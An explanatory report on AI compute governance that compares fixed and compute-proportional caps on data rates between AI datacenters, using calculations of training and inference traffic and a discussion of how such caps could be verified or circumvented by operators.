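# Fixed or compute-proportional limits on links between AI datacenters

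## What a link cap is and why its form matters

A link cap is a legal or treaty limit on the rate at which data may pass between AI datacenters. It is meant to stop developers from evading a limit on the size of each datacenter by training one AI model across several at once. The idea comes from research on how governments might verify agreements about AI development. A link cap has two main forms. A fixed cap allows the same number of bits per second whatever the size of the datacenters, while a proportional cap allows a set number of bits per second for each unit of computing capacity or electrical power at the datacenters being linked.

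Suppose a law forbids any AI datacenter that draws more than 1 gigawatt (GW). A company builds two 1 GW sites 200 kilometers apart, leases optical fiber between them and trains a single model on both. (A site is one datacenter or campus that the rules count as a single facility.) Both sites pass inspection, but the training run uses 2 GW, and a third site would bring it to 3 GW. The law therefore does little to limit the size of training runs.

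Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to spread training across datacenters. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, explain that permits and electricity for the largest runs are hard to obtain in one place. They put the largest runs of mid-2025 at well above 100 megawatts (MW) and cite projections of 5 gigawatts (GW) or more by 2030. By mid-2025, OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 across several datacenters and Google had done the same with Gemini 1.5, though neither company has published the distances between sites. Kryś and colleagues also describe "compute structuring", in which a developer deliberately splits a run into smaller workloads to keep each one below a regulatory threshold. The thresholds they discuss limit the total computation used to train a model. A limit on site size is even more vulnerable to splitting because it does not cover the total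 across sites, whereas a threshold on total computation applies, at least on paper, to the whole run wherever it takes place.

A lawmaker could count linked sites as one facility. A link cap instead leaves the sites legally separate and keeps the bandwidth between them too low for joint training.

### What passes between the sites

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Because chips differ in speed, regulators and researchers often count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing capacity. A model is a large set of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts in steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of data and work out how every parameter should change. The list of these changes, called the gradient, has one entry per parameter, so it is about as large as the model. Llama 3.1 405B, which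 Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, so its gradient takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per entry.

Storage is usually measured in bytes and network speed in bits, with eight bits to the byte. A link of 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) therefore carries 12.5 gigabytes per second and takes about 65 seconds to move that gradient once.

The usual way to split one model's training between two sites is data parallelism, in which each site holds a full copy of the model and works on different data. At the end of each step, the sites synchronize by exchanging gradients, averaging them and applying the same update, so their copies match again. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that each participant must send at least one full gradient per step and receive another. At the 6.2-second step time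 they use for Llama, this requires 131 gigabytes per second in each direction, or roughly a terabit (1,000 gigabits) per second. Methods that synchronize less often need far less bandwidth.

A site that sums its own chips' gradients before sending them counts as one participant, so it sends one gradient per training step whether it has a thousand accelerators or several hundred thousand. Much of the argument over whether a link cap should be fixed or proportional to compute depends on this fact.

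Inference, which is running a trained model to answer users, requires far less traffic between machines than training. Its inputs and outputs are tokens (words or pieces of words) of about two bytes each, and separate copies of the model don't need to communicate. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a pod (a small group of tightly connected accelerators) of 128 H100s running Llama takes in about 85 kilobytes of tokens per second, and that the same pod's gradient traffic in training would be about 1.5 million times larger. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) did a similar calculation for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, and got a ratio of about 100,000. They then measured traffic between two machines with two GPUs each, which averaged around 1 gigabyte per second in training and 10 kilobytes per second in inference. The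 test used only four GPUs, and datacenters do more than answer questions in text, but the gap is large enough to allow for considerable error.

Latency is the delay before data sent from one site arrives at the other. Light in fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a 1,000-kilometer link adds about five milliseconds each way, and more bandwidth doesn't reduce that delay. The delay is negligible for a 65-second transfer but can matter a lot for traffic made up of many small messages.

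### The two forms at 100 megawatts and at 1 gigawatt

The table compares the two forms using limits invented for illustration. The fixed limit is 100 Gbit/s between any two sites. The proportional limit is 1 Gbit/s for each megawatt at one site, where both sites are the same size. The two limits are equal at 100 MW per site, which is as much power as the largest datacenter of 2010 could draw, according to Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), an advocacy article. The calculation assumes 1.4 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, including cooling.

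| | Two sites of 100 MW | Two sites of 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents per site | about 70,000 | about 700,000 |
| Fixed limit: permitted rate | 100 Gbit/s | 100 Gbit/s |
| Fixed limit: rate per H100-equivalent | 1.4 Mbit/s | 0.14 Mbit/s |
| Fixed limit: time to send Llama's gradient | 65 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Proportional limit: permitted rate | 100 Gbit/s | 1,000 Gbit/s |
| Proportional limit: rate per H100-equivalent | 1.4 Mbit/s | 1.4 Mbit/s |
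| Proportional limit: time to send Llama's gradient | 65 seconds | 6.5 seconds |

This example assumes a step time of about six seconds. Under the fixed limit, both pairs of sites spend over a minute on an exchange that should fit within one step, so the joint run is roughly ten times slower than it would be on an unrestricted link. Under the proportional limit, the small pair has the same delay, but the gigawatt pair's exchange takes only 6.5 seconds. The gigawatt pair loses very little time if its sites can send data while they compute (called overlap). In this example, the proportional limit obstructs the small sites and lets the large ones train together, which is nearly the opposite of what a size limit is meant to do.

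Under the fixed limit, a site with ten times the chips gets a tenth of the allowance per chip, even though it can serve about ten times the users and so has more data to move for legitimate reasons. Tightening the proportional limit to 0.1 Gbit/s per megawatt would bring the gigawatt pair back to 100 Gbit/s, but it would also cut the 100 MW pair to 10 Gbit/s.

The example holds the model and the step time constant, but real operators would not. A company with ten times the chips would probably train a larger model, whose larger gradient would use up part of the extra allowance. Much of the case for a proportional limit depends on how large that part is, which is an empirical question.

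### Four tests for a limit

Whatever its form, a link cap has to slow large training runs that span several sites. It cannot make them impossible, since an operator can always accept a longer run. Scher and Thiergart, writing about pods, aim to make training take around a hundred times longer. Between whole sites, a smaller slowdown may be enough. Two equal sites with a perfect link finish a run in half the time one site would need, so if a cap more than halves their joint speed, one site alone is faster. With ten equal sites, the cap must slow the run more than tenfold to have the same effect. The more sites a developer could use, the stricter the cap must therefore be.

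The cap should also allow ordinary use: inference, backups, customers' data, and the delivery of finished models to the sites that will run them. This is harder than the ratios above suggest, because a finished model is about the same size as its gradient. A link that can deliver a model in a minute can also synchronize one every minute, and the two uses differ only in how often the transfers occur. For pods, Scher and Thiergart tentatively suggest a limit so low that loading Llama into memory would take about 75 days, so they would open the full connection at intervals, perhaps once every 48 hours.

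A link cap also has to be checked. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that traffic monitoring takes only a couple of weeks of engineering work to install, but they call their own software version "trivially spoofable" because the operator controls the machines that do the measuring. Physical inspection of the cables and network equipment is more reliable, provided the inspectors find all of it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how an operator could tamper with a few devices and use them as a bridge that carries averaged gradients between supposedly separate clusters. Both fixed and proportional caps have this weakness. A proportional cap also requires verifying the amount of chips or power at each end, and it gives the operator a reason to overstate that amount.

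Finally, a limit should keep working over time. A figure that blocks joint training this year may permit it once developers learn to train with less communication, and may restrict ordinary traffic if that traffic grows. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a paper on how states could pause AI development, warns that limits on chip networking may quickly lose their effect as low-communication training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart expect the gap between gradients and tokens to persist but think the particular numbers may have to change. A proportional limit changes automatically as sites grow, but the table gives some reason to doubt that it changes in the right direction.

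These tests conflict. A very low fixed limit is effective at slowing joint training but burdens large sites, while a generous proportional limit tends to spare large sites but do little to slow joint training.

### From fixed sets to links between datacenters

Limits on interconnection entered AI governance at the scale of small groups of chips rather than datacenters. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND introduced the "fixed set", a small group of chips that have fast connections to one another but are hard to connect to chips outside the group. The owner can use a fixed set for modest work but cannot combine many of them for frontier training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how exporters could use the idea to sell network-limited chips to countries that they would not supply with normal ones.

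*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes letting pre-authorized chips communicate freely with each other while drastically limiting their communication with everything else, but it leaves the best limit to further research. More than a year later, O'Gara and colleagues, including Kulp, still listed the pod's size and outside bandwidth as unsolved. As an alternative, they described a cap on the number of connected chips or on the total bandwidth between them, which a regulator could raise or lower according to what each operator is permitted to do. The limit would then vary by operator, but by the regulator's decision rather than by a formula tied to capacity.

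Scher and Thiergart moved the restriction from the chip to the network equipment around it, so that it could apply to chips already in use. Their pods would connect through switches with a slow and a fast setting, and cameras and visiting inspectors would monitor them.

All of this happens inside a datacenter. The same reasoning applies to links between datacenters, since gradients are larger than tokens there too, but the specific numbers don't apply. A pod of 128 chips has little to send except tokens, whereas a site with 70,000 chips has many kinds of traffic. Such a site also has enough capacity to train a large model without using any outside link, and only the size limit can address that. O'Gara and colleagues foresee a need to govern systems of several clusters, perhaps in different countries, and expect this to be more complex and costly.

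The closest existing practice at the level of a whole datacenter is limiting uploads to make models harder to steal. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed this in 2024 so that a thief would need a very long time to copy a model out, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Anthropic includes such limits among its security measures. Preventing theft requires a different limit from deterring joint training. Scher and Thiergart point out that a ten-hour wait for each exchange of gradients may well deter joint training, but a model that someone can steal in ten hours is not secure.

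As of December 2026, no law or treaty appears to cap the data rate between AI datacenters. The closest legal text is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence development. The draft uses the data rate between machines as one way to decide which chips form a single cluster. Chips joined by a fast connection come under monitoring, but the draft does not forbid the connection. Scher and colleagues say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

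The US Congress has not taken up the idea in its best-known proposals either. The official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), describes a pause on advanced AI development and a new federal agency, but does not mention links or the size of sites. A separate Sanders bill, discussed by Resilience, would place a moratorium on AI datacenters themselves. The diplomatic outlook is also poor. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying America must stay ahead of China, and that the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable.

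## How much traffic training across sites needs

The data rate a link must support is the number of bits in each exchange divided by the time available to send them. In ordinary data-parallel training, where sites exchange gradients at every step, this rate depends only on the number of bits sent per parameter, the share of parameters the model uses for each token, the speed of the chips and the batch size, and not on the model's total size.

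### From the gradient to the link

The payload of each exchange is one gradient, commonly sent at 16 bits per parameter. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, distinguish this payload from network traffic, which also depends on how the machines combine their gradients. Two sites swap gradients, while larger groups often form a ring and pass partial sums from neighbor to neighbor. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, show that each of n participants must receive at least 2(n − 1)/n numbers per parameter, which is 1 for two participants and approaches 2 for many. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) applies the same factor to datacenters on a ring. But if each site sends half of its data to each of its two neighbors, every link carries about one gradient in each direction per step, however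 many sites take part.

The time available depends on how long a step takes to compute. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token: two to run the model forward and four to work out the gradient. So

step time = 6 × active parameters × tokens per batch ÷ useful operations per second

The useful operations per second are those of all the chips in the run, at every site, after subtracting the time they spend waiting. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. With full overlap, the sites send data throughout the step, and dividing the bits in a gradient by the step time gives the rate each link needs:

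rate = bits per parameter × (total ÷ active parameters) × useful operations per second ÷ (6 × tokens per batch)

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so the ratio in the middle is 1 and the rate depends on computing speed divided by batch size, not on the size of the model. Doubling the number of parameters doubles the size of the gradient, but also the time the chips take to compute it. A link fast enough for a dense model of 400 billion parameters is therefore fast enough for one of 4 trillion on the same chips with the same batch size.

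Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s with batches of about 16 million tokens. If each chip ran at 40% of its peak of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, a step took 6.1 seconds and the formula gives 1.07 terabits per second (Tbit/s), which agrees with the rate implied by Scher and Thiergart's figures.

Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. This reduces the arithmetic per token, but a large batch uses nearly every expert, so the gradient still covers all the parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has about 18 times as many parameters as it uses for each token, so training it requires about 18 times the traffic of training a dense model at the same computing speed and batch size.

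Van Berkel (2026) reached the same relation in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, while studying whether satellites could train large models, and noted that the number and width of a model's layers cancel. He counts 12 bytes per parameter rather than two, to include weights and related numbers as well as gradients, which raises the estimated traffic sixfold. He takes a batch of a million tokens as typical.

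JAX's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a guide to training on Google's TPUs, covers a case closer to a proportional limit. Each machine has its own connection to the wider network, so bandwidth grows with the number of chips, and that number also cancels out. Each tightly connected group, whatever its size, then needs a batch of at least about 71,000 tokens. A proportional limit between equal sites likewise effectively sets a minimum batch per site, and a developer who can reach that minimum loses no speed by adding chips.

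### Critical batch size

Since the batch size is in the denominator, a developer could reduce the traffic by using larger batches, but only up to a point. Each batch gives an estimate of the best direction in which to change the parameters. A larger batch makes the estimate more precise, but beyond a certain precision the model learns little more per step. Researchers call the batch size at which the gains fall off sharply the critical batch size.

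Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, express the cost of a large batch as

training tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)

A training run at the critical batch size needs twice as much data and computation as a small-batch run that reaches the same quality. At ten times the critical batch size, it needs eleven times as much.

Researchers at the chip company Cerebras trained about 400 language models of 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters with different batch sizes and amounts of data. They found that the critical batch size does not depend on model size and grows with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens, so quadrupling the data about doubles it. They also compared this law with an older result from training the language model BERT. Doubling the batch to 16.8 million tokens had not sped up that run, and the law puts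 its critical batch size at about 12 million.

An earlier study by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues used different data and settings and found almost the same exponent, 0.47 compared with 0.46 in Bergsma and colleagues' fit. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise finds that the relation between batch size and the number of steps barely changes with model size but does change with the amount of data. Under a link cap, a developer who builds a larger model must therefore also train it on more data to justify a larger batch and so get by with a slower link.

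The critical batch size grows during a run. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it at different points in training and recommend starting with small batches and enlarging them as it grows. They trained a one-billion-parameter model this way in 43% fewer steps, with slightly better results. A run across sites may therefore need its fastest link near the beginning, or have to spend that phase at one site. The critical size also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Bergsma and colleagues used AdamW, long the standard choice. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that the newer Muon stays efficient at batch sizes where AdamW does not, which would lower the traffic needed.

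With a law for the batch size, the formula can show how the bandwidth needed grows with the size of the sites. Suppose each pair compared earlier, one of 100 MW sites and one of 1 GW sites, trains a dense model for 100 days at 40% of peak speed, on 40 tokens per parameter and at the critical batch size. By this calculation, the 100 MW pair trains a model of 1.4 trillion parameters with batches of about 220 million tokens and needs 0.7 Tbit/s. The 1 GW pair trains a model of 4.5 trillion parameters with batches of about 370 million tokens and needs 4 Tbit/s.

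Ten times the computing power therefore needs about six times the link rate. This result does not depend heavily on how the critical batch size grows with training computation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows only with the sixth root, which would make the increase in link rate nearly sevenfold. They also cite a finding by DeepSeek researchers that the growth is closer to the cube root, which would make the increase a little under fivefold. In every case, the required link rate rises with the size of the sites, but less than proportionally.

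Per megawatt at one site, these figures come to about 7 Gbit/s for the small pair and 4 Gbit/s for the large one. A limit of 1 Gbit/s per megawatt would slow the small pair about sevenfold and the large pair about fourfold. The limit would barely slow the gigawatt sites only if their steps still took six seconds when training Llama. Steps that long would require a batch of 1.4 billion tokens, more than ten times the critical batch size for Llama's training data.

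A developer with a slow link can reduce the number of exchanges by using a batch above the critical size. Suppose a run at the critical batch size needs exactly the rate its link provides, and a cap then cuts that rate by a factor of ten. With the same batch, the run takes ten times as long. With a batch ten times larger, the link is fast enough, but by Bergsma and colleagues' equation the run needs 5.5 times as much data and takes 5.5 times as long. Even an unlimited batch would only halve the number of exchanges, so a strict cap keeps at least about half its effect on training that synchronizes at every step.

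### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

The most detailed public design for a very large training run across many sites is in *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, an article by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. The design would put a datacenter beside each of 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW to spare. A 4,800-kilometer fiber network would connect the datacenters, which would have about 10 GW of power in total.

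That much power would run about 51,000 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, which hold 3.7 million GPUs. At 30% of peak speed, they would deliver about 5.5 × 10²¹ useful operations per second. Epoch AI assumed the GPUs would train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, on 2,000 trillion tokens. The run would use about 5 × 10²⁸ operations and take about 100 days.

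Epoch AI extrapolated Bergsma and colleagues' law to get a batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. Dividing the training data by the batch size gives about 1.8 million steps, which over 100 days is about 4.8 seconds per step. The formula for step time gives the same figure.

Each exchange must move 72 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 1,000 terabits). Epoch AI assumed that the chips would sit idle during the exchange and allowed this to lengthen the run by at most 5%, which leaves about a quarter of a second per step. A link of 6 petabits per second (Pbit/s) between neighboring sites sends the gradient in 190 milliseconds, and propagation through the fiber adds 24 milliseconds. The MAREA cable under the Atlantic can carry 200 Tbit/s, a thirtieth as much.

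Even the smallest site's racks could send data fast enough to fill its links, which need to be as fast as the largest site's. At about 300 MW, the smallest site would hold around 1,530 racks, with network ports totaling 44 Pbit/s. That is enough for a 6 Pbit/s link to each neighbor and for traffic inside the site.

Such a network would cost little compared with the datacenters it connects. Epoch AI estimates about $53,000 per kilometer to bury the cable and $6,700 per kilometer for the fiber and casing, for a total of $290 million. Optical switches would add $120 million, bringing the network to about $410 million. The datacenters would cost about $90 billion to build, and the racks another $150 billion. Developers would have little financial reason to economize on bandwidth, because the network would be less than 0.2% of the combined cost.

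The batch size is the least certain number in the design. The largest dataset in Bergsma and colleagues' main experiments had about 550 billion tokens, so Epoch AI extrapolated their law by a factor of more than 3,600. A smaller problem is that the law applies to the minimum number of tokens a run could use, and a run at the critical batch size uses twice the minimum. Correcting for this would reduce the batch to about 800 million tokens and raise the traffic by almost 40%.

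### The effect of overlap

The 6 Pbit/s figure assumes that computation and communication alternate. Kryś and colleagues give the example of a step that takes four seconds to compute and one second to synchronize, so communication takes up a fifth of the training time. Fully overlapping the two would remove this delay. The sites in Epoch AI's design would then have the whole 4.8 seconds to send 1.15 petabits, which requires 240 Tbit/s, a twenty-fifth of Epoch AI's 6 Pbit/s figure for the same run.

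Real runs can send gradients during part of each step. The chips compute the gradient from the model's last layer back to its first, so they can start sending the last layer's part while they work on the others, as Epoch AI notes. This backward computation takes about two-thirds of a step. If the sites could send data throughout it, they would need 360 Tbit/s. But chips usually process a batch in small pieces and add up the gradients, so the final sums are ready only near the end, which leaves less time to send them. To use the whole step, the developer has to begin the next batch before the previous exchange has finished and accept that each update arrives a little late.

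NVIDIA has shown, at a much smaller scale, that overlapping communication with computation works over long distances. It trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model on about 3,000 GPUs split between two datacenters about 1,000 kilometers apart. With this overlap, training ran at more than 96% of the speed it reached in a single datacenter.

The next table shows how long Epoch AI's 100-day run would take at different link rates. The calculation keeps the batch fixed and ignores propagation delay.

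| Rate of each link | Time to send the gradient | Length of run without overlap | Length of run with full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Pbit/s | 0.19 seconds | 104 days | 100 days |
| 1 Pbit/s | 1.15 seconds | 124 days | 100 days |
| 240 Tbit/s | 4.8 seconds | 200 days | 100 days |
| 24 Tbit/s | 48 seconds | 1,100 days | 1,000 days |
| 2.4 Tbit/s | 480 seconds | 10,100 days | 10,000 days |

A cap just below 6 Pbit/s would barely slow training, even for a developer who cannot overlap communication with computation at all. Lowering the cap to 1 Pbit/s would add 20 days to that developer's run, but no time to a run with full overlap. Overlap makes less difference at lower rates, because it can at most halve the length of a run. To make the run take ten times as long, a cap would have to be 24 Tbit/s with full overlap and about 27 Tbit/s with none. Uncertainty about overlap therefore changes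 the estimate of the rate training comfortably uses by a factor of 25, but changes the estimate of the rate that would slow it tenfold by only about 10%.

A regulator who converts these rates into a proportional limit faces a form of the same problem. The table below divides each rate by power and by number of GPUs, first for the whole run and then for an average site of about 435 MW and 160,000 GPUs.

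| | Without overlap (6 Pbit/s) | With full overlap (240 Tbit/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Per MW in the whole run | 600 Gbit/s | 24 Gbit/s |
| Per GPU in the whole run | 1.6 Gbit/s | 0.065 Gbit/s |
| Per MW at an average site | 13,800 Gbit/s | 550 Gbit/s |
| Per GPU at an average site | 37 Gbit/s | 1.5 Gbit/s |

The same design can therefore give any figure from 24 to 13,800 Gbit/s per megawatt. Overlap changes the figure by a factor of 25, and basing it on the site or the whole run changes it by a factor of 23.

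Agreement between two such figures can also mislead. With full overlap, Llama's run needed about 0.067 Gbit/s per GPU, almost exactly the same as Epoch AI's run. Epoch AI's newer GPUs do nearly four times as much useful work per second, and its mixture-of-experts model multiplies the traffic by 18, but its batch is almost 70 times larger, which happens to cancel both increases. The 10 GW run would need only 13 Tbit/s to train a dense model with the same batch, but about 16 Pbit/s to train the original model with a batch of 16 million tokens.

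### Limits set by data movement

Moving data can slow a training run within a site as well as between sites. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a three-month run could become before moving data within and between chips left the chips partly idle. Under their baseline assumptions, efficiency starts to fall at about 10²⁸ operations, and delays make a three-month run impossible beyond about 10³¹. The cause is again the batch size. Larger models need more training data, and if the batch does not grow as fast as the data, the run needs more steps. To finish on time, the developer must divide each step among more chips, and each chip's share eventually becomes so small that moving the numbers takes longer than doing arithmetic on them.

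Epoch AI's design, at 5 × 10²⁸ operations, is past the point where efficiency starts to fall in that model. The two analyses differ mainly in their assumptions about batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use about 4 million tokens in their simplified calculation, less than a two-hundredth of the batch in the 10 GW design. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary of their paper for a wider audience, puts the start of the decline at 2 × 10²⁸ operations, or around 3 × 10³⁰ if batch size can grow as fast as Zhang and colleagues found.

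A batch of 4 million tokens would rule out the 10 GW design. By the formulas above, a step would last 17 milliseconds, and each link would need 66 Pbit/s even with full overlap. The 24-millisecond propagation delay alone would be longer than the step. Training across distant sites at this scale is therefore practical only if very large batches work about as well as Bergsma and colleagues' law predicts.

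Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also distinguish a cluster from a capped link. A developer whose cluster is short of bandwidth can speed up a run by adding GPUs along with more network equipment, even though each GPU does less useful work. When a fixed cap limits the exchange between sites, adding chips at either end does not speed up the exchange.

Data parallelism is one of several ways to divide a run, and their comparison of the alternatives shows a gap in the formula. Tensor parallelism, which splits individual calculations between chips, needs so much communication that developers use it only over the fastest connections. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips different layers of the model, so only the intermediate results for each token have to pass between groups. Llama passes 16,384 numbers per token from one layer to the next. If its layers were divided between two sites, training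 on batches of 16 million tokens would send about 4.2 terabits in each direction per step, compared with 6.5 terabits for the gradient in data parallelism.

Unlike data parallelism, pipeline parallelism does not need a faster link when the batch is smaller, because batch size cancels out of the rate. The sites must keep many small pieces of the batch in progress at once, or each will wait for the other. For Llama, the pipeline would need only about two-thirds of the link rate that data parallelism needs, so a cap based on the gradient formula alone would be somewhat too loose.

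## How much traffic ordinary use needs

A link cap must be higher than the rate ordinary use needs and lower than the rate joint training needs. Training that synchronizes at every step needed about 0.7 Tbit/s between the two 100 MW sites and about 4 Tbit/s between the two 1 GW sites. The rate for ordinary use is harder to establish because ordinary use includes several kinds of traffic, and companies publish little about most of them.

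### Limits for a pod and for four GPUs

Scher and Thiergart calculated a limit for a pod of 128 H100s running Llama 3.1 405B. They started from Meta's report that 16 GPUs can process about 5,000 input tokens per second, or 40,000 for the pod. Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can identify each one, and the pod needs about 85 kilobytes per second inbound. It generates output more slowly, so it needs only about 17 kilobytes per second outbound.

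In standard training the same pod would send 131 gigabytes of gradients per second, but a developer facing a cap would find ways to send less. Scher and Thiergart assume that the developer compresses each exchange 100-fold and synchronizes once every 100 steps. The pod then sends 8.12 gigabytes every 620 seconds, or 13.1 megabytes per second. Their suggested limit of 1 Mbit/s (125 kilobytes per second) would slow the run by a factor of about 100 and still leave enough bandwidth for the tokens.

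Training needs 1.5 million times the data rate of inference, but the assumptions about compression and synchronization reduce that to about 150 times. A limit that slows training a hundredfold is therefore only about 1.5 times the rate that inference needs. Scher and Thiergart call this limit illustrative. Under it, Llama would take about 75 days to load.

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a similar limit on their four older Nvidia A100 GPUs, with a 100 Gbit/s link between the two machines. They served the text model, an image generator and a video generator. Text traffic averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image traffic, at one request every two seconds, peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second. Video produced less traffic than images because each clip took so long to compute. All three stayed below the researchers' chosen threshold of 1 megabyte per second. Ordinary training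 averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second, and even a run that synchronized only every 500 steps set off the alarm. Loading a model also exceeded the limit.

The threshold itself does not apply to larger systems. Four GPUs making one image every two seconds came within a third of it, and a commercial service handles far more requests. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore recommend setting the limit based on the number of requests and the size of the model's outputs. Their monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds, and their test left out techniques that large services use to speed up inference, at least one of which can produce much more traffic than the tokens do.

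### Traffic with users

For newer hardware, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that each GPU handles at most about 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes per token. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI chips, measured a peak of 12,587 tokens per second per GPU for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. The peak had been 4,021 before rack-scale connections let the software spread the model over more GPUs, so the traffic per GPU can change quickly.

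Epoch AI's 10 GW design had 3.7 million GPUs, which implies about 370,000 for a 1 GW site. If each GPU served users at 10,000 tokens per second, the site would exchange 7.4 gigabytes per second with its users, or about 59 Gbit/s. A 100 MW site would exchange a tenth as much. This traffic grows in proportion to computing capacity because each added GPU can serve additional users.

Real messages contain more than the tokens themselves. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a typical service streams each output token in a separate message, which labels and identifiers bring to about 250 bytes. At that size, a group of 256 GPUs writing 385,000 tokens per second sends 0.77 Gbit/s, and a datacenter with 200,000 GPUs sends about 600 Gbit/s. Cankaya treats this as a minimum, since a datacenter also has other traffic with the outside world. However, an operator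 under a strict cap could avoid most of this extra data by putting many tokens in each message.

Images require more traffic than text. In Cankaya's tests, a fast image generator produced about 300 times as much data per GPU-hour as a language model, before packaging. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from the verification company Lucid Computing, allows for images with a limit of 1 Gbit/s (125 megabytes per second) per rack of 72 GPUs, averaged over a minute. The brief estimates that such a rack would receive 5 to 6 megabytes per second of text input, or 30 to 60 if the input included many images, so the limit is more than double the highest estimate. An AI model produced the brief's calculations, and Lucid Computing had not yet built or tested the design.

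The next table scales the four figures to whole sites by number of GPUs, ignoring differences between chips.

| | Per GPU | 100 MW site (37,000 GPUs) | 1 GW site (370,000 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart: text, Llama on H100s | 0.005 Mbit/s | 0.2 Gbit/s | 2 Gbit/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin: text, newer hardware | 0.16 Mbit/s | 5.9 Gbit/s | 59 Gbit/s |
| Cankaya: text, one message per token | 3 Mbit/s | 110 Gbit/s | 1,100 Gbit/s |
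| Lucid Computing: proposed limit, with images | 14 Mbit/s | 510 Gbit/s | 5,100 Gbit/s |

The gap between training and inference traffic is far smaller for sites than for pods, because a site sends only one gradient for all its chips, while its user traffic is the total across those chips. By Sarbakysh and Moskvin's figure, joint training needs about 120 times as much traffic as users do at 100 MW and about 70 times as much at 1 GW. By Cankaya's figure, the ratio at 1 GW is less than four. Lucid Computing's limit, applied to a whole 1 GW site, would be higher than the rate joint training needs.

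A link cap does not have to cover users' traffic, because companies can carry that traffic on separate networks. Meta's *10x Backbone* (2025) describes one such arrangement, in which the Classic Backbone connects Meta's datacenters to the places where its network meets outside carriers, and the Express Backbone connects the datacenters to one another. A regulator could cap networks like the Express Backbone and leave those like the Classic Backbone uncapped.

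That exemption would leave a large loophole. A connection of 59 Gbit/s can carry Llama's gradient in 110 seconds, and one of 1,100 Gbit/s can carry it in six. Two sites could send each other gradients disguised as customers' requests, so inspectors would need to confirm that traffic on the exempt connections goes to users. Cankaya estimates that equipment to fingerprint everything crossing a datacenter's boundary would cost under $900,000, even with 100 times the expected traffic, at a datacenter that cost about $9.3 billion.

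### Traffic between datacenters

Companies also move large amounts of data between their own sites. Google does so to keep copies safe from local disasters, to store data near the people who use it, and to balance storage between clusters so that less busy ones do not sit idle (Nawrot and Morton, *Effingo*, 2023). Its copying service moves more than 1.2 exabytes (1.2 million terabytes) a day, according to GIXtools' *Google's scientists lift lid on Effingo at Sigcomm 2024* (2024), a repost of a trade-press report. That is an average of about 110 Tbit/s. If 50 clusters shared it equally, each would send 2.2 Tbit/s, which falls between the rates that the 100 MW and 1 GW pairs need for joint training. However, the total covers all of Google's services, and the figure of 50 is an assumption, since the number of clusters is given only as "dozens" in the report.

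Meta's *AI Impact on Backbone* reports that copying data, keeping it fresh and running inference across regions increased traffic by 30 to 50%, although its engineers had expected AI traffic to stay mostly inside datacenters. Converge Digest's *Meta's Networking @Scale*, an account of the same 2024 talk, adds that demand from AI had more than doubled every year since 2022. A summary by the software company ZenML quotes the speakers as calling model serving "somewhat modest on the backbone", though growing fast, and says that moving fresh data between regions was starting to cost more than the computing.

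A regulator could not set a cap directly from these totals, partly because some of the traffic may be the kind the cap is meant to prevent. Meta is now building its AI Backbone, which joins nearby sites into larger GPU clusters. Each pair of fibers carries 51.2 Tbit/s, and the capacity between one pair of sites is already twice that of the global backbone Meta built over the previous ten years.

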